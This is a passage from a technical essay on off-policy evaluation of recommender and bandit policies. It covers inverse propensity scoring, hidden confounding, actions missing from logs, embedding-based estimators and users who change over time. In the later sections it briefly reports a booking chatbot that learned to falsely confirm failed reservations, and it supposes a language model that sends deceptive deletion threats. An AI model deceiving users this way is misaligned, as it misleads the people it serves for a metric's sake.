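The best estimator is good enough to screen policies before a live test. Gilotte and colleagues argue that missing a real improvement is worse than a false alarm, because nobody will test the discarded policy, whereas a live test soon reveals a false alarm. By that standard, cutting the missed improvements from 64% to 16% is a large gain. But 44% of the policies that looked better offline were not better live, so live tests are still necessary.

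The test conditions also somewhat favored the estimators. The control group's log came from the same weeks as the live result, so users' tastes and the range of products had no time to change between the two. A company that scores a policy on last month's log doesn't have that advantage. The researchers had invented the two best estimators themselves and tested them on the system they had designed them for.

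### Hidden causes in the log

Criteo knew its own propensities, but many analysts, especially those working with public datasets, don't know theirs and estimate them by counting how often the old system showed each item. Jeunen and London (2023) showed in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* how these estimates can lead analysts to choose the wrong policy.

In a version of their example, a streaming service recommends either a jazz playlist or a pop playlist. Jazz fans, who make up 40% of users, always play the jazz playlist when it is recommended, and other users never do. All users play the pop playlist 70% of the times it is recommended. Always recommending jazz would therefore average 0.40 plays per recommendation, and always recommending pop would average 0.70.

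The old system recommends jazz to 90% of jazz fans and 10% of other users, but its log doesn't record who is a fan. Jazz made up 42% of the recommendations, so the analyst uses 0.42 as the propensity. Fans who were offered jazz make up 36% of the rows, and all of them pressed play, so the estimate for always recommending jazz is 0.36/0.42 = 0.86. The estimate for pop is 0.70, which is correct. The analyst therefore picks jazz, even though pop is much better.

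Being a jazz fan is the hidden common cause here, since it affects both what the system recommends and how the user responds. More data wouldn't help, as the wrong policy came out ahead in Jeunen and London's simulations even with two million rows. The usual checks on a log don't detect the problem either. One compares the propensities with how often each item appears, but these must agree because the analyst got the propensities by counting. Another checks that the weights average 1, which they do because 42% of the rows have a weight of 1/0.42 and the rest have a weight of zero. Jeunen and London proved that this check passes for any target policy when the propensities come from counting.

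The mistake disappears if the old system saves the probability it used for each recommendation. The 36% of rows in which a fan played jazz then have a propensity of 0.9, and 0.36/0.9 gives the correct answer of 0.40, even though the analyst doesn't know who the fans are. Randomness in the old system also helps, and in this example the counted propensities give the right ranking once the system makes the less suitable recommendation more than about 22% of the time.

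*Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026) describes how Netflix serves a small share of its traffic with a randomised policy and records the exact probability of each choice as it is made. Engineers then apply inverse propensity scoring (IPS) to these logs to compare new models with the one in production before any A/B test.

### Comparisons with live results, 2025–2026

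Large companies' recent experience with IPS varies with how well they know their propensities. At Pinterest, where the logging policy includes some uniform exploration, engineers used IPS to evaluate a system that adjusts advertisers' bids automatically. *Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest* (2026) reports an estimated 2.77% rise in revenue on the last day of a campaign and a 3.02% fall in the cost per click on earlier days. A live test on Pinterest's advertising platform then confirmed that the new system worked. This success is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how often the offline estimate would have been wrong, because companies seldom run live tests of policies that did badly offline.

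The weights are harder to calculate at Meta because auctions, audience targeting and business rules change what users see after a model ranks the advertisements, and nobody logs the resulting probabilities. *Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) estimated the weights by training a classifier to predict which policy had produced a given pairing of user and advertisement. If the classifier estimates that a pairing is three times as likely to come from the new policy as from the old one, the pairing gets a weight of 3.

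Malmir and colleagues compared six estimators on a simulator and on production traffic from a large system that predicts clicks on advertisements. The estimator that most often picked out the best policy in production used the weights to train a reward model focused on the kinds of pairing the new policies would produce, then added a doubly robust correction. They also derived a rule for when the log is not enough. If a new policy would often choose pairings that the old system hardly ever produced, the company should run an A/B test instead.

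Airbnb has returned to testing on live users, but with fewer of them. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that offline evaluation takes an hour or two but isn't accurate enough to choose candidates for A/B tests, which take weeks. Propensities are difficult to obtain from Airbnb's complicated system, and the standard offline score for rankings often doesn't match the number of bookings.

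Their intermediate step is *interleaving*, which merges the old and new rankings into a single list and credits each booking to the ranking that supplied the listing. The system takes the next listing from each ranking in turn. If the two listings differ, they go into the merged list as a competing pair, and a coin flip at the start decides their order. If they are the same, neither ranking gets credit. Because each user compares both rankings directly, the method needed about a fiftieth of the traffic of an A/B test. A related method needed as little as a hundredth. Both help engineers quickly choose what to put through a full A/B test, but they still expose live users to the new ranking.

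### Using the weights inside a live test

IPS can sometimes identify the better of two policies more reliably than an A/B test, even though it estimates each policy's value less precisely. Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026) found this in simulations reported in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*. They used data from the Chinese video app Kuaishou on how much 1,411 users watched of each of 3,327 videos, which let them calculate the true value of any policy. They simulated 10,000 A/B tests between two fairly similar recommenders. Comparing the two groups' averages led to the wrong choice in 27.49% of the tests, while applying IPS to group A's data alone did so in 9.05%.

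The explanation lies in the variance of a difference:

Var(V̂_A − V̂_B) = Var(V̂_A) + Var(V̂_B) − 2 Cov(V̂_A, V̂_B)

In an A/B test the two groups contain different people, so the covariance between their estimates is zero. When both estimates come from one log, they tend to be wrong in the same direction. For example, if the log contains unusually keen viewers, both recommenders look better than they are, but the difference between them hardly changes.

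This advantage can disappear when the policies are very different, because the weights become too large. The simulation was also designed to meet every assumption of the proof, with exact propensities, no hidden causes and no changes in users' tastes. It shows that using averages to analyse an A/B test wastes data, but not that a real log would outperform a real test.

Several researchers have therefore brought the weights into the live test itself. At Criteo, Rohde (2025) and co-workers derived a family of unbiased estimators that are more precise than the difference in averages when the two systems are similar. Jeunen treats the whole A/B test as one log, whose logging policy is a mixture of the two policies under test. If π gets a share p of the traffic and π′ gets the rest, each reward has the weight

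[π(a|x) − π′(a|x)] / [p π(a|x) + (1 − p) π′(a|x)]

When both policies would certainly show the same item, the weight is zero, because the response adds noise without helping to tell the policies apart. If two recommenders agree on 90% of visits, and clicks vary about equally on all visits, removing the visits where they agree cuts the variance to roughly a tenth. Jeunen proved that, with the best choice of β, this estimator never has a higher variance than the difference in averages. Konishi and colleagues arrived at the same weights for groups of equal size. In their simulations, the rate of wrong choices fell to 5% with 100 to 200 observations, compared with 350 to 400 using ordinary averages.

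The gain in precision depends on the assumption that a response reflects only the current context and the current item. If a new recommender has spent two weeks steering its users towards short videos, they may respond differently to a documentary than the other recommender's users do, even when both groups are shown the same one. The difference in averages includes that effect. The weighted estimator excludes it, so it can be less informative about changes in taste despite being more precise.

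### Choosing the logging probabilities, 2026

Most of the methods so far take the log as given, but a company can also decide in advance how its logging policy should randomise. Douglas and colleagues worked out which logging probabilities give the smallest error. If the company knows nothing about users' tastes or the policies it will want to evaluate, the safest choice is to show every item equally often, as Yahoo did. This protects against the worst case but can require far more data. In one of their simulations, the target policy chose among the ten best of 10,000 items. A logging policy that concentrated on the ten items with the highest estimated rewards needed 1,000 observations to match the accuracy of 100,000 uniformly random ones.

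If the company knows the target policy and has a good idea of the click rates, the best logging probabilities are proportional to

π(a|x) √q(x,a)

The target policy's probabilities matter because the items it shows most often contribute most to the estimate. The square root gives extra weight to items that people often click on, since clicks produce large errors when a propensity is small. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, users would stream one item 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the target policy shows the popular one only 10% of the time. The best logging policy shows it 25% of the time. The estimate then has about 24% less variance than a live test of the target policy with the same number of users. Users also stream something on 30% of visits instead of 18%.

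For a target policy that always makes the same choice in a given context, the best logging policy is the target policy itself, so there is nothing to gain over a live test. The formula also requires the click rates, which are much of what the company is trying to find out. Douglas and colleagues show that using noisy estimates makes the result less precise, and they recommend first pulling the estimates towards their average. Where even that is impractical, they suggest simple policies that favour promising items to an adjustable degree. Some of these never show the least promising items, which adds a little bias but lowers the variance.

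A logging policy that gives precise estimates can expose users to almost the same treatment as a live trial, which off-policy evaluation was supposed to avoid. In the worked example, the target policy shows B 90% of the time, and the formula gives a logging policy that shows B on about 93% of impressions. If B were a risky message instead of a harmless product, the company would have to choose between a precise estimate and limiting users' exposure to B.

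Related work in November 2026 covers more specialised cases. *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* (2026) looks for the logging policy whose data give the most precise estimate of the difference between a new policy and the one in production. Biswas and Zhu (2026), in *Adaptive Budgeted Data Acquisition for Robust Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Loggers*, consider an analyst who can't redesign the logging policies but can pay for more data from several existing ones. Their algorithm repeatedly buys from whichever source is expected to reduce error most per unit of cost, prioritising the target policy whose value is least certain.

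Biswas and Zhu combine the sources by dividing by the average propensity across the whole collection instead of the propensity of the source that produced each row. Suppose one system shows B 20% of the time, another shows it 1% of the time, and each supplies half of 1,000 impressions. With separate propensities, a click on B has a weight of 4.5 if it came from the first system and 90 if it came from the second, and the standard error is about 0.065. Using the average propensity of 0.105 gives every click on B a weight of about 8.6 and reduces the standard error to about 0.028. Only the combined data have to cover the target policy's choices, so a source that never showed B can still be useful.

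## Actions the logs never contain, 2020–2026

Combining logs from several systems helps only if at least one of those systems sometimes took the action being evaluated.

Suppose a subscription service emails customers whose plans are about to lapse. Its old system always sent the same plain reminder, and 20% of customers renewed. A new system would send that reminder 70% of the time and a new message the other 30%. If 60% of customers would renew after the new message, the new system's value is 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.32. The engineers have a year of logs from the old system and want to know this value before they send the new message to anyone.

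### Two worlds with the same log

If 20% of customers renew after the plain reminder and 60% renew after the new message, the new system's overall renewal rate is 32%. If the rate for the plain reminder is still 20% but nobody renews after the new message, the overall rate is 14%.

A row with context x, message a and response r turns up in the log with probability

p(x) × π₀(a|x) × p(r|x,a)

The two worlds differ only in p(r|x,a) for the new message, for which π₀(a|x) is zero. Every possible log therefore has the same probability in both worlds. An estimator uses only the log and the two policies, so the same log gives the same estimate in both worlds. Since the true values are 0.18 apart, that estimate must be wrong by at least 0.09 in at least one of them.

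When the logs never contain a message, engineers can't estimate its effect by using a better formula or a longer log that also lacks it. They need something from outside the data, such as an assumption about their customers or the responses of people who have received the message.

### What the usual estimators report

The inverse-propensity estimator gives every row in this log a weight of 0.7, because the old system sent the plain reminder with probability 1 and the new one would send it with probability 0.7. The estimate is 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.14. The estimator treats the new message as if nobody would respond to it, so the estimate is too low by 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.18. The engineers would conclude that the new system is worse than the old one, although its true response rate of 0.32 is 60% higher than the old system's 0.20.

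The general formula comes from Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*. Writing U(x) for the actions that the logging policy never takes in context x, the bias is

− Σₓ p(x) Σ_{a in U(x)} π(a|x) q(x,a)

The average importance weight and the share of the target policy's choices that the logging policy would never make add up to 1 in expectation. Here the average weight is 0.7, so about 30% of the new system's choices are missing from the log. The check needs only the logged propensities and the target policy, so there is little reason to leave it out of an evaluation.

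The average weight shows how often the new system would take actions missing from the logs, but it doesn't measure how people would respond to them. It also can't distinguish an action the old system could never take from one it would take very rarely. If the old system had sent the new message to one customer in a million, 99% of logs with 10,000 rows would contain no example of it, and in those logs the average weight would still be about 0.7.

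Self-normalisation, which divides by the sum of the weights, hides the gap by producing a more sensible-looking estimate. It turns 0.14 into 0.14/0.7 = 0.20, which is the old system's renewal rate. Using this estimate amounts to assuming that the new message works exactly as well as the old one.

The direction of the error depends on how the company scores responses. Suppose it scores each complaint as −1 and everything else as 0. If 2% of customers complain about the plain reminder and 40% would complain about the new message, the new system's true score is 0.7 × (−0.02) + 0.3 × (−0.40) = −0.134. The plain estimator again counts the unseen message as zero, now the best possible score, so it treats any untried tactic as harmless. Its estimate for the new system is −0.014, which looks like an improvement on the old system's −0.02.

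The problem gets worse when a company uses the estimator to choose among many policies, because it can end up choosing one whose faults all lie in actions the logs don't contain. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example with rewards between −1 and 0. A good policy has a value of −0.1 and a bad one −0.7, but the bad one takes unlogged actions at least 60% of the time. The company may choose the bad policy even with infinite data. In their experiments, policies learned with the plain estimator were much worse when rewards were shifted from a 0-to-1 scale to a scale from −1 to 0, although the underlying problem was the same.

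### The interval the log leaves open

If the response rate to the new message could be anything from 0 to 1, the new system's value lies between 0.14 and 0.14 + 0.3 = 0.44. The interval is 0.3 wide because 30% of the new system's choices are missing from the log and rewards have a range of 1. A longer log makes the 0.14 more precise but doesn't change the interval's width. Since the old system's value of 0.20 falls inside the interval, we can't tell from the log which system is better.

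The economist Charles Manski introduced bounds of this kind in 1990. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, apply them to logged policies and then narrow them with a further assumption, that similar users respond similarly. Formally, the average reward for an action may change by at most L times the distance between two users. For a user i who never had a chance of receiving the action, the lowest possible average reward is then

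max over j of [ μ(xⱼ) − L × d(xᵢ, xⱼ) ]

where j runs over the users who did have a chance of receiving it, μ is their average reward and d is the distance.

Suppose the subscription service had sent its new message only to customers who used the product on at least ten days a month, and 50% of those who used it on exactly ten days renewed. If the renewal rate can change by at most three percentage points per day of use, then between 44% and 56% of customers with eight days of use would renew after receiving the message. For customers with no use, the range is 20% to 80%.

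Khan and colleagues tested this method on an hour of Yahoo's random news log. They simulated an old policy that kept less promising articles away from people who seemed unlikely to click, and used its log to evaluate policies that showed those articles more widely. The region missing from the log covered between 4.3% and 16.8% of the data points. With L set to 1, their intervals were 74% to 92% narrower than intervals that assumed only that rewards lie between 0 and 1. A fitted model that extrapolated to the missing users overestimated the policies' values.

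L is hard to choose. A value is too small if observed users differ by more than it allows, which can be checked in the log, but responses may be much less smooth where the log has no data. Khan and colleagues recommend working backwards from the decision. In their example, a company that wants a click rate of at least 4.5% from one of the policies can count on it as long as L is at most 0.5. People who know the site can then debate whether 0.5 is plausible, which is more useful than debating whether the model is right.

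This method requires that at least one user received the action. In *Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions*, Kishimoto, Muroi and colleagues (2026) distinguish *deficient* actions, which the logging policy never takes in some contexts, from *new* actions, which it never takes in any context. A message sent only to frequent users is deficient for everyone else. A message that no user has received is new, so there are no responses from similar users to reason from, and the interval returns to its full width of 0.3.

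### Restricting the policy or filling in the reward

Sachdeva and colleagues compared three ways of learning a policy from a log with missing actions.

The simplest method is to forbid the missing actions and share their probability among the rest. For the subscription service, this means sending everybody the plain reminder, which has a value of 0.20. The estimate is reliable, but it is the value of a different policy. *DOLCE* (2025) makes this point about a family of methods that change the target policy to fit the log. One of them, which the statistician Edward Kennedy proposed in 2019, estimates what would happen if the odds of an action were multiplied by some factor. This can be sensible when people sometimes receive the action, but if they never do, the odds are zero and multiplying them changes nothing.

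A company can also fill in the missing rewards. It can cautiously assume the worst possible reward, which the plain estimator already does when rewards range from 0 to 1. Or it can train a model on the logged responses and use its predictions for the missing actions, as the doubly robust estimator does automatically. That estimator's correction term removes the model's errors on logged actions, but it can't correct errors on missing actions because the log contains no responses to them. If the model predicts that 35% of customers would renew after the new message, the estimate is 0.14 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.245. If the true rate is 60%, the company can't discover the error from the log.

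The remaining option is to use the average weight to cap how often a policy may take missing actions. With a cap of 10% and rewards between 0 and 1, the missing responses can't shift the estimate by more than 0.1. Sachdeva and colleagues preferred this approach. They tested all three options on data about credit-card fraud and on CIFAR-10, a collection of labelled photographs, where an action was a guess at what a photograph showed. Forbidding missing actions did badly. Capping them and the doubly robust estimator did best, but the estimator got much worse when its reward model had fewer features. Capping was unaffected because it doesn't need a reward model.

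These tests simulated missing actions by deleting those the logging policy chose less than 1% of the time. An established system usually avoids an action because it seems poor, so caution about such actions is reasonable. But the service's new message is missing because nobody had written it yet, so its absence from the log is no evidence that it works badly or that it is safe. The cap doesn't test the message either, so a company that allows itself 10% unlogged messages will send one in ten customers a message it has never evaluated.

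### Describing actions by their features

A shop that has never sold a particular red coat has probably sold other red coats. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, use this idea to compute weights from a description of the action, called an *embedding*, instead of the action itself. If e is the description, the weight is

w(x,e) = p(e|x,π) / p(e|x,π₀)

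or how often the target policy would produce an action with that description, divided by how often the logging policy did. The logging policy no longer needs to have taken every action, only to have covered every description.

In an example with three actions and three possible descriptions, the actions are films, and the description is the home page shelf on which a film appears. A film can appear on different shelves at different times.

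| Film | Old system shows it | New system shows it | On adventure shelf | On science-fiction shelf | On documentary shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 20% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| B | 20% | 80% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| C | 80% | 0% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The old system never showed film A, so the ordinary estimator misses a fifth of the new system's choices. But viewers saw something on the adventure shelf 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 30% of the time under the old system, and would see something on it 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 45% of the time under the new one. The weight is therefore 1.5 for adventure, about 0.56 for science fiction and 1.2 for documentaries. The logs cover all three shelves, and the largest weight has fallen from 4 to 1.5, which also makes the estimate more precise.

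The estimate is unbiased if the action affects the reward only through its description. In the example, viewers must respond only to the film's shelf. Saito and Joachims call this assumption "no direct effect" and acknowledge that it is hard to verify from a log. It is impossible to verify for an action that the log lacks altogether. The two-worlds argument applies again, since the logs would be identical whether film A were as popular as the other films on its shelf or twice as popular.

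The experiments on the embedding method mostly test precision. In simulations with 10,000 rows, the ordinary estimator's mean squared error was 1.4 times the embedding method's with 10 actions and 12.4 times with 5,000. The embedding method also performed well when the logging policy excluded up to 900 of 1,000 actions, but the simulated rewards depended only on the action's description, so the key assumption held by design. On ZOZOTOWN's fashion log, a version with automatic feature selection beat the ordinary estimator in about 80% of runs. That log came from the policy that showed every item at random, so no actions were missing.

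### When the description leaves out the tactic

Suppose the subscription service's log stores only the label "send reminder", and a language model writes the text. The company replaces the model with one that falsely tells some customers their files will be deleted on Friday. Both systems send a reminder every time, so the logged label is the same and every weight is 1. The estimate is therefore 0.20, but the true value is still 0.32.

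The average weight is now also 1, so checking it no longer reveals the gap. Whether an action is inside the support depends on how the analyst describes it, and with a coarse enough description, every action is inside.

A more detailed description helps only if it includes whatever makes the new message work. Recording the topic, length and time of sending doesn't help if the two messages match on all three. Adding a feature for "threatens a loss" would separate them, but no logged message has that feature, so the average weight drops back to 0.7 and the logs again lack the response to the new message. The embedding method can evaluate a new tactic if it works through features that appear in the logged messages. If the tactic works through a feature that doesn't, omitting that feature from the description makes the estimate wrong without warning, and including it leaves the estimate with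 no data.

The usual way of tuning the method adds to this risk. Saito and Joachims found that dropping some relevant features often improved accuracy, because the gain in precision outweighed the bias. In one simulation with 20 features, the error was lowest when four were dropped. They therefore recommend using the log to choose which features to keep. This is sensible for a clothing catalogue, but the log can't show that a feature matters if that feature never varied in the logged data.

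New combinations of familiar features are a more hopeful case. Kishimoto and colleagues use the example of film thumbnails, which vary in the characters shown and in the position and size of the title. A log may contain every position and every size without containing every pairing. The simplest assumption is that the effects add up:

q(x,a) = q₁(x, f₁) + q₂(x, f₂) + … + q_d(x, f_d)

where f₁ to f_d are the action's features. If 20% of customers renew after a plain reminder, 24% after one that uses their name and 26% after one with a deadline, then 30% should renew after a message with both. But the combination might seem personal and urgent, and persuade 45%, or it might seem creepy and persuade 10%. Kishimoto and colleagues relax the assumption by letting a chosen group of features interact, provided the log contains every combination within that group. The same question arises for persuasion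 strategies built from familiar messages.

The method learns a policy by mixing the feature-based estimator with the doubly robust one. In simulations, the feature-based estimator alone did worse as the interactions it ignored grew stronger, and the mixture relied more on the doubly robust part. On data from the video app Kuaishou, the mixture was much better at choosing among new videos than a regression on the same features. The regression and the purely additive method did no better than picking new videos at random, which suggests that a plausible list of features may predict little.

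### Borrowing from similar items and other places

Large recommenders often work in two stages. A *candidate generator* cuts millions of items down to a short list, from which a policy chooses. Replacing the generator brings in items the old system could not have shown. *Off-Policy Evaluation of Candidate Generators in Two-Stage Recommender Systems* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting old items stand in for similar new ones. The method groups the items so that each group contains at least one old item, and computes the weights for groups. A reward model then predicts how a new item's reward differs from that of its stand-in. The estimate is unbiased if the model gets these differences right, even if it overestimates every reward by the same amount.

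To test the stand-in method, Wang and colleagues deleted 40 of the 80 items from ZOZOTOWN's random log and estimated the click rate of the shop's bandit algorithm, which chose from all 80. The method had a mean squared error of 4.9 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ for the doubly robust estimator, or typical errors of about 0.07 and 0.13 percentage points. But the algorithm's click rate was only 0.15 points above the random policy's, so even the better method was typically off by almost half of the difference the shop would care about. Most of the remaining error was bias, which more data would not remove.

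The error also depended on group size. It was 8.9 × 10⁻⁷ with five groups, 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ with 20, and 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ with 40. Large groups combine unlike items, while very small ones match each new item to a single old one. The hidden items were ordinary clothes from the same shop, so similar old items were easy to find. A message that uses a new kind of pressure may have no similar message in the logs.

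Evidence about an action missing from the logs can also come from a place that has already tried it. In *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito (2026) consider a hospital that wants to use other hospitals' records to evaluate a treatment it has never given. Their estimator pools records from similar hospitals, reweights them to match the local patients, and uses a reward model to account for the remaining differences. At least one hospital in the group must have given the treatment to comparable patients. The estimate is unbiased only if the model also predicts exactly how responses differ between hospitals, which Natsubori and colleagues don't expect in practice.

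In tests on Kuaishou's data with ten simulated populations, the method stayed accurate even when 80% of the videos were new to the target population. However, the populations differed only in their mix of users and in what the old systems showed them. A given user responded to a given video in the same way in every population. Real countries may also differ in how people respond, so a message that works in one may backfire in another.

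Some recent work aims to avoid badly supported policies instead of evaluating them. Chapagain (2026), in *CASP*, scores each candidate policy by its estimated value minus a penalty, λB, where λ sets how cautious the company wants to be. For a policy with a single stage,

B = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a|x)² / π₀(a|x)

In the previous section's shop, the new policy shows item B 90% of the time. The penalty term is about 4 if the old system showed B on 20% of impressions and 81 if it showed B on 1%. With λ at 0.001, the penalty lowers the estimated click rate from 0.095 to 0.091 in the first case and to 0.014 in the second. For an action the old system never took, the denominator is zero and the penalty is infinite. The method also reports how much of each policy lies outside the support. Its guarantees assume that the log covers every policy under comparison, so it can help a company reject an untested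 tactic but can't show what effect the tactic would have.

### The KuaiRand audit

The KuaiRand dataset offers a rare chance to see how much a real log leaves out, because Kuaishou occasionally replaced a recommended video with one picked at random from a pool of 7,583. *When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu et al., 2026) compared these random insertions with the app's ordinary recommendations for the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos.

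Users watched an average of 33.6% of a video when it was recommended in the ordinary way and 13.3% when it was inserted at random, counting anything over a video's full length as 100%. Both figures cover the same people and the same videos, so most of the difference must come from which user saw which video, how often and in what circumstances. Using the ordinary log to measure how appealing the videos are would overestimate their appeal by a factor of about 2.5.

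To make the comparison, Zhang and colleagues had to drop 1,788 videos that these users had seen only as random insertions. These videos made up about a quarter of those in the random log. Dropping them and a few other rows left 76% of the random impressions. An analyst with only the ordinary log could not have measured how these users responded to the dropped videos, even if some had a small chance of appearing and never did.

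The missing videos mattered less than their number suggests. When Zhang and colleagues put them back and broke down the squared gap between the two logs' averages for 38 categories of content, the random-only videos accounted for 3.65% of it. Differences in how much people watched the same video accounted for 72%. This small average effect is reassuring about the app's missing videos as a group, although a few of them could still have unusual effects. Zhang and colleagues could measure the effect only because the app had shown those videos to people at random.

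A modest amount of random data was enough to remove most of the average error. Zhang and colleagues measured the gap for each category during nine days in April 2022 and used it to correct the ordinary averages for the following eight days, which reduced the average error from 0.185 to 0.025. The audit covers one app over a few weeks and includes only the users who had watched a wide enough range of categories, about half of the total. Other services may need more random data or more frequent corrections.

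### The cost of bringing a tactic into the support

To get this information, Kuaishou sometimes showed people videos they didn't want to watch. Companies are often reluctant to do even that. *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) notes that when there are many possible actions, it is hard to give each one some chance of appearing without making the service worse for customers. Khan and colleagues add that random logging can be ethically unacceptable when some actions are undesirable and the stakes are high.

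Using a tactic on only a small share of customers doesn't reduce the number who have to experience it. To measure a 60% response rate with a standard error of two percentage points, the subscription service needs about 600 people to receive the new message saying their files will be deleted. It can send the message to all 600 customers in a small trial, or to 1% of 60,000 customers during normal logging. The second method makes the exposure look like routine data collection, and the customers are less likely to have been asked for consent.

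Using data from elsewhere still means that other people were exposed to the tactic. If a service in another country has already sent the false warning, its log may help, but only because its customers were deceived. The same is true of a log from a company that used the tactic by accident. Volunteers in a controlled study can at least consent and learn the truth afterwards, but because they know they are in a study, they may respond differently from customers who think they are about to lose their files.

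One booking chatbot learned to tell users that a failed reservation had gone through. Logs from an honest chatbot contain failed bookings and users' responses to hearing about them, but not what users do when they believe a false confirmation, such as going to the airport. There is no obvious substitute for this missing data.

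## Estimators for users who change in response to the policy, 2000–2023

Estimates from a log can rank policies wrongly even if the log contains every action a new policy would take. The estimators described so far score each impression separately, but what people saw yesterday may affect how they respond today, and the old policy chose what the people in the log saw.

Take an invented news app whose users each visit twice. At each visit the app shows one story, which is either plain or written to provoke outrage. The old policy picks an outrage story 10% of the time, at random. One outrage story is enough to change what a reader clicks on next:

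| | Click rate on a plain story | Click rate on an outrage story |
|---|---|---|
| First visit | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Second visit, after a plain story | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Second visit, after an outrage story | 0.05 | 0.40 |

A policy that always shows outrage stories gets clicks on 10% of first visits and 40% of second visits, so its true value is 0.25. A policy that always shows plain stories has a value of 0.20.

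The inverse-propensity estimator gives each outrage impression a weight of 10, so on average its estimate for the outrage policy equals the click rate on outrage stories in the log. That rate is 0.10 at first visits. At second visits it is 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.13, because only a tenth of the readers who get an outrage story have seen one before. The average over the two visits is 0.115, less than half the true value. The estimate for the plain policy is 0.1925, which is nearly right because most readers in the log had seen plain stories.

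The plain policy therefore scores much higher on the logged data, although the outrage policy would get more clicks. More data wouldn't fix this error, and the usual checks don't detect it, because the propensities are exact, the log contains both kinds of story, and the weights average 1. An analyst who wanted to know whether outrage stories hook readers would conclude that readers mostly ignore them.

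A natural repair is to add what each reader saw last time to the context. The log then correctly shows that readers who have seen one outrage story click on 40% of further ones. But the estimate stays at 0.115 because it still averages over the readers in the log, and nine in ten of them saw a plain story on their first visit, while none would have under the outrage policy. The proof that the estimator is unbiased assumes that p(x), the frequency of each context, is the same under both policies, but the policy determines p(x) once the context includes the reader's history.

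### Experiments on people with different pasts

The click rates in this example are invented, but real responses also depend on earlier exposure. For example, people get bored with a repeated article, and Yahoo's engineers removed this effect from the score by counting distinct views. Researchers can study these effects more cleanly by showing people the same items and varying what they saw before.

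In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and showed them 50 comic strips, ten from each of five series. Two series were political, one conservative and one liberal, and the others were about family life, office life and assorted gags. One group of 40 people saw the series in rotation, while another 38 people saw all ten strips from one series before moving on to the next. Everyone rated the same 50 strips from 1 to 9, in less than half an hour.

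Both orders contain exactly the same strips, so an estimator that weights single impressions would predict the same average rating for each. But people rated the liberal political strips 0.57 points higher in rotation than in a block, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.84. The differences for the conservative and family strips were 0.45 and 0.29 points. The gags and the office strips showed no clear difference.

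These averages combine larger effects in opposite directions. Daily comic readers rated each series 0.4 to 0.7 points higher in blocks, while less frequent readers rated each 0.6 to 1.5 points higher in rotation. For the office strips, the two effects almost cancelled out, leaving a difference of 0.05.

The subgroups were small, with about 16 daily readers and 22 others for each order. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat each person's ratings as independent, and a generous rater tends to be generous throughout. Tiredness may explain some of the difference, since the block order put one whole series at the end of the session. Tiredness would still violate the assumption that responses are fixed, but a chance surplus of generous raters in one group would not.

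Google's experiments on ads blindness, the effect of poor ads on later clicking, ran on live search traffic for months. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain that an ordinary A/B test mixes the immediate effect of different ads with the slower change in people's habits. The change in habits is often much smaller, so seasonal variation in the immediate effect can hide it.

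One solution is to run the A/B test for a long time and then put both groups on the same system. Any difference that remains must come from what the groups saw earlier. But the result is available only after the treatment ends, which can take several months.

They therefore added a comparison that runs during the test. One set of users gets the new ad system throughout. Each day, a fresh set, drawn at random from a large pool of users who otherwise see the old system, gets the new one for that day only. Both sets see the same system that day, but only the first has had time to get used to it.

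The one-day users are in the same position as people in a log, because the old policy shaped their history before they saw the new policy's choice. In the news app, returning readers like them would click on 13% of outrage stories, while readers who had been seeing only outrage stories would click on 40%. Single-impression weighting leaves out this difference, which is part of the policy's effect.

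Hohnhold and colleagues tracked this gap for ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, people's propensity to click followed a roughly exponential curve to a new level and settled there. Hohnhold and O'Brien traced the change to the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked on, measured by the ads' relevance and the pages they led to. The effect was strong enough on smartphones that Google cut the ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. The team reports that this benefited both users and the business, although a short A/B test might have favoured more ads.

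Google also used these studies to build a model that predicts long-term changes from short-term measurements. The team had little data to train it on, since each data point required exposing people to a treatment for about three months. The model worked for a fairly wide range of changes to which ads appeared, but the team found changes to the page's design much harder to predict.

### Weighting whole sequences

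The single-impression estimate for the news app is wrong because it corrects for the story a reader sees now but not for the reader's earlier visits. The remedy is to weight the reader's whole sequence of visits, or *trajectory*. In *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000) described several ways to do this for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies sequences of decisions.

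Write h₂ for everything that has happened to a reader before the second story appears. Under a policy π, the probability of a particular pair of visits is

p(x₁) × π(a₁|x₁) × p(r₁|x₁,a₁) × π(a₂|h₂) × p(r₂|h₂,a₂)

The logging policy gives the same expression with π₀ in place of π. The factors that describe the reader are identical in both, so they cancel in the ratio, and what remains is the trajectory's weight:

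w = [π(a₁|x₁) / π₀(a₁|x₁)] × [π(a₂|h₂) / π₀(a₂|h₂)]

The second response may depend on the first story in any way, because p(r₂|h₂,a₂) cancels whatever form it takes. The analyst doesn't have to measure anyone's preferences or know how they change. But readers must not influence each other. If an angry reader forwards stories to friends, the friends' clicks depend on what the policy showed someone else.

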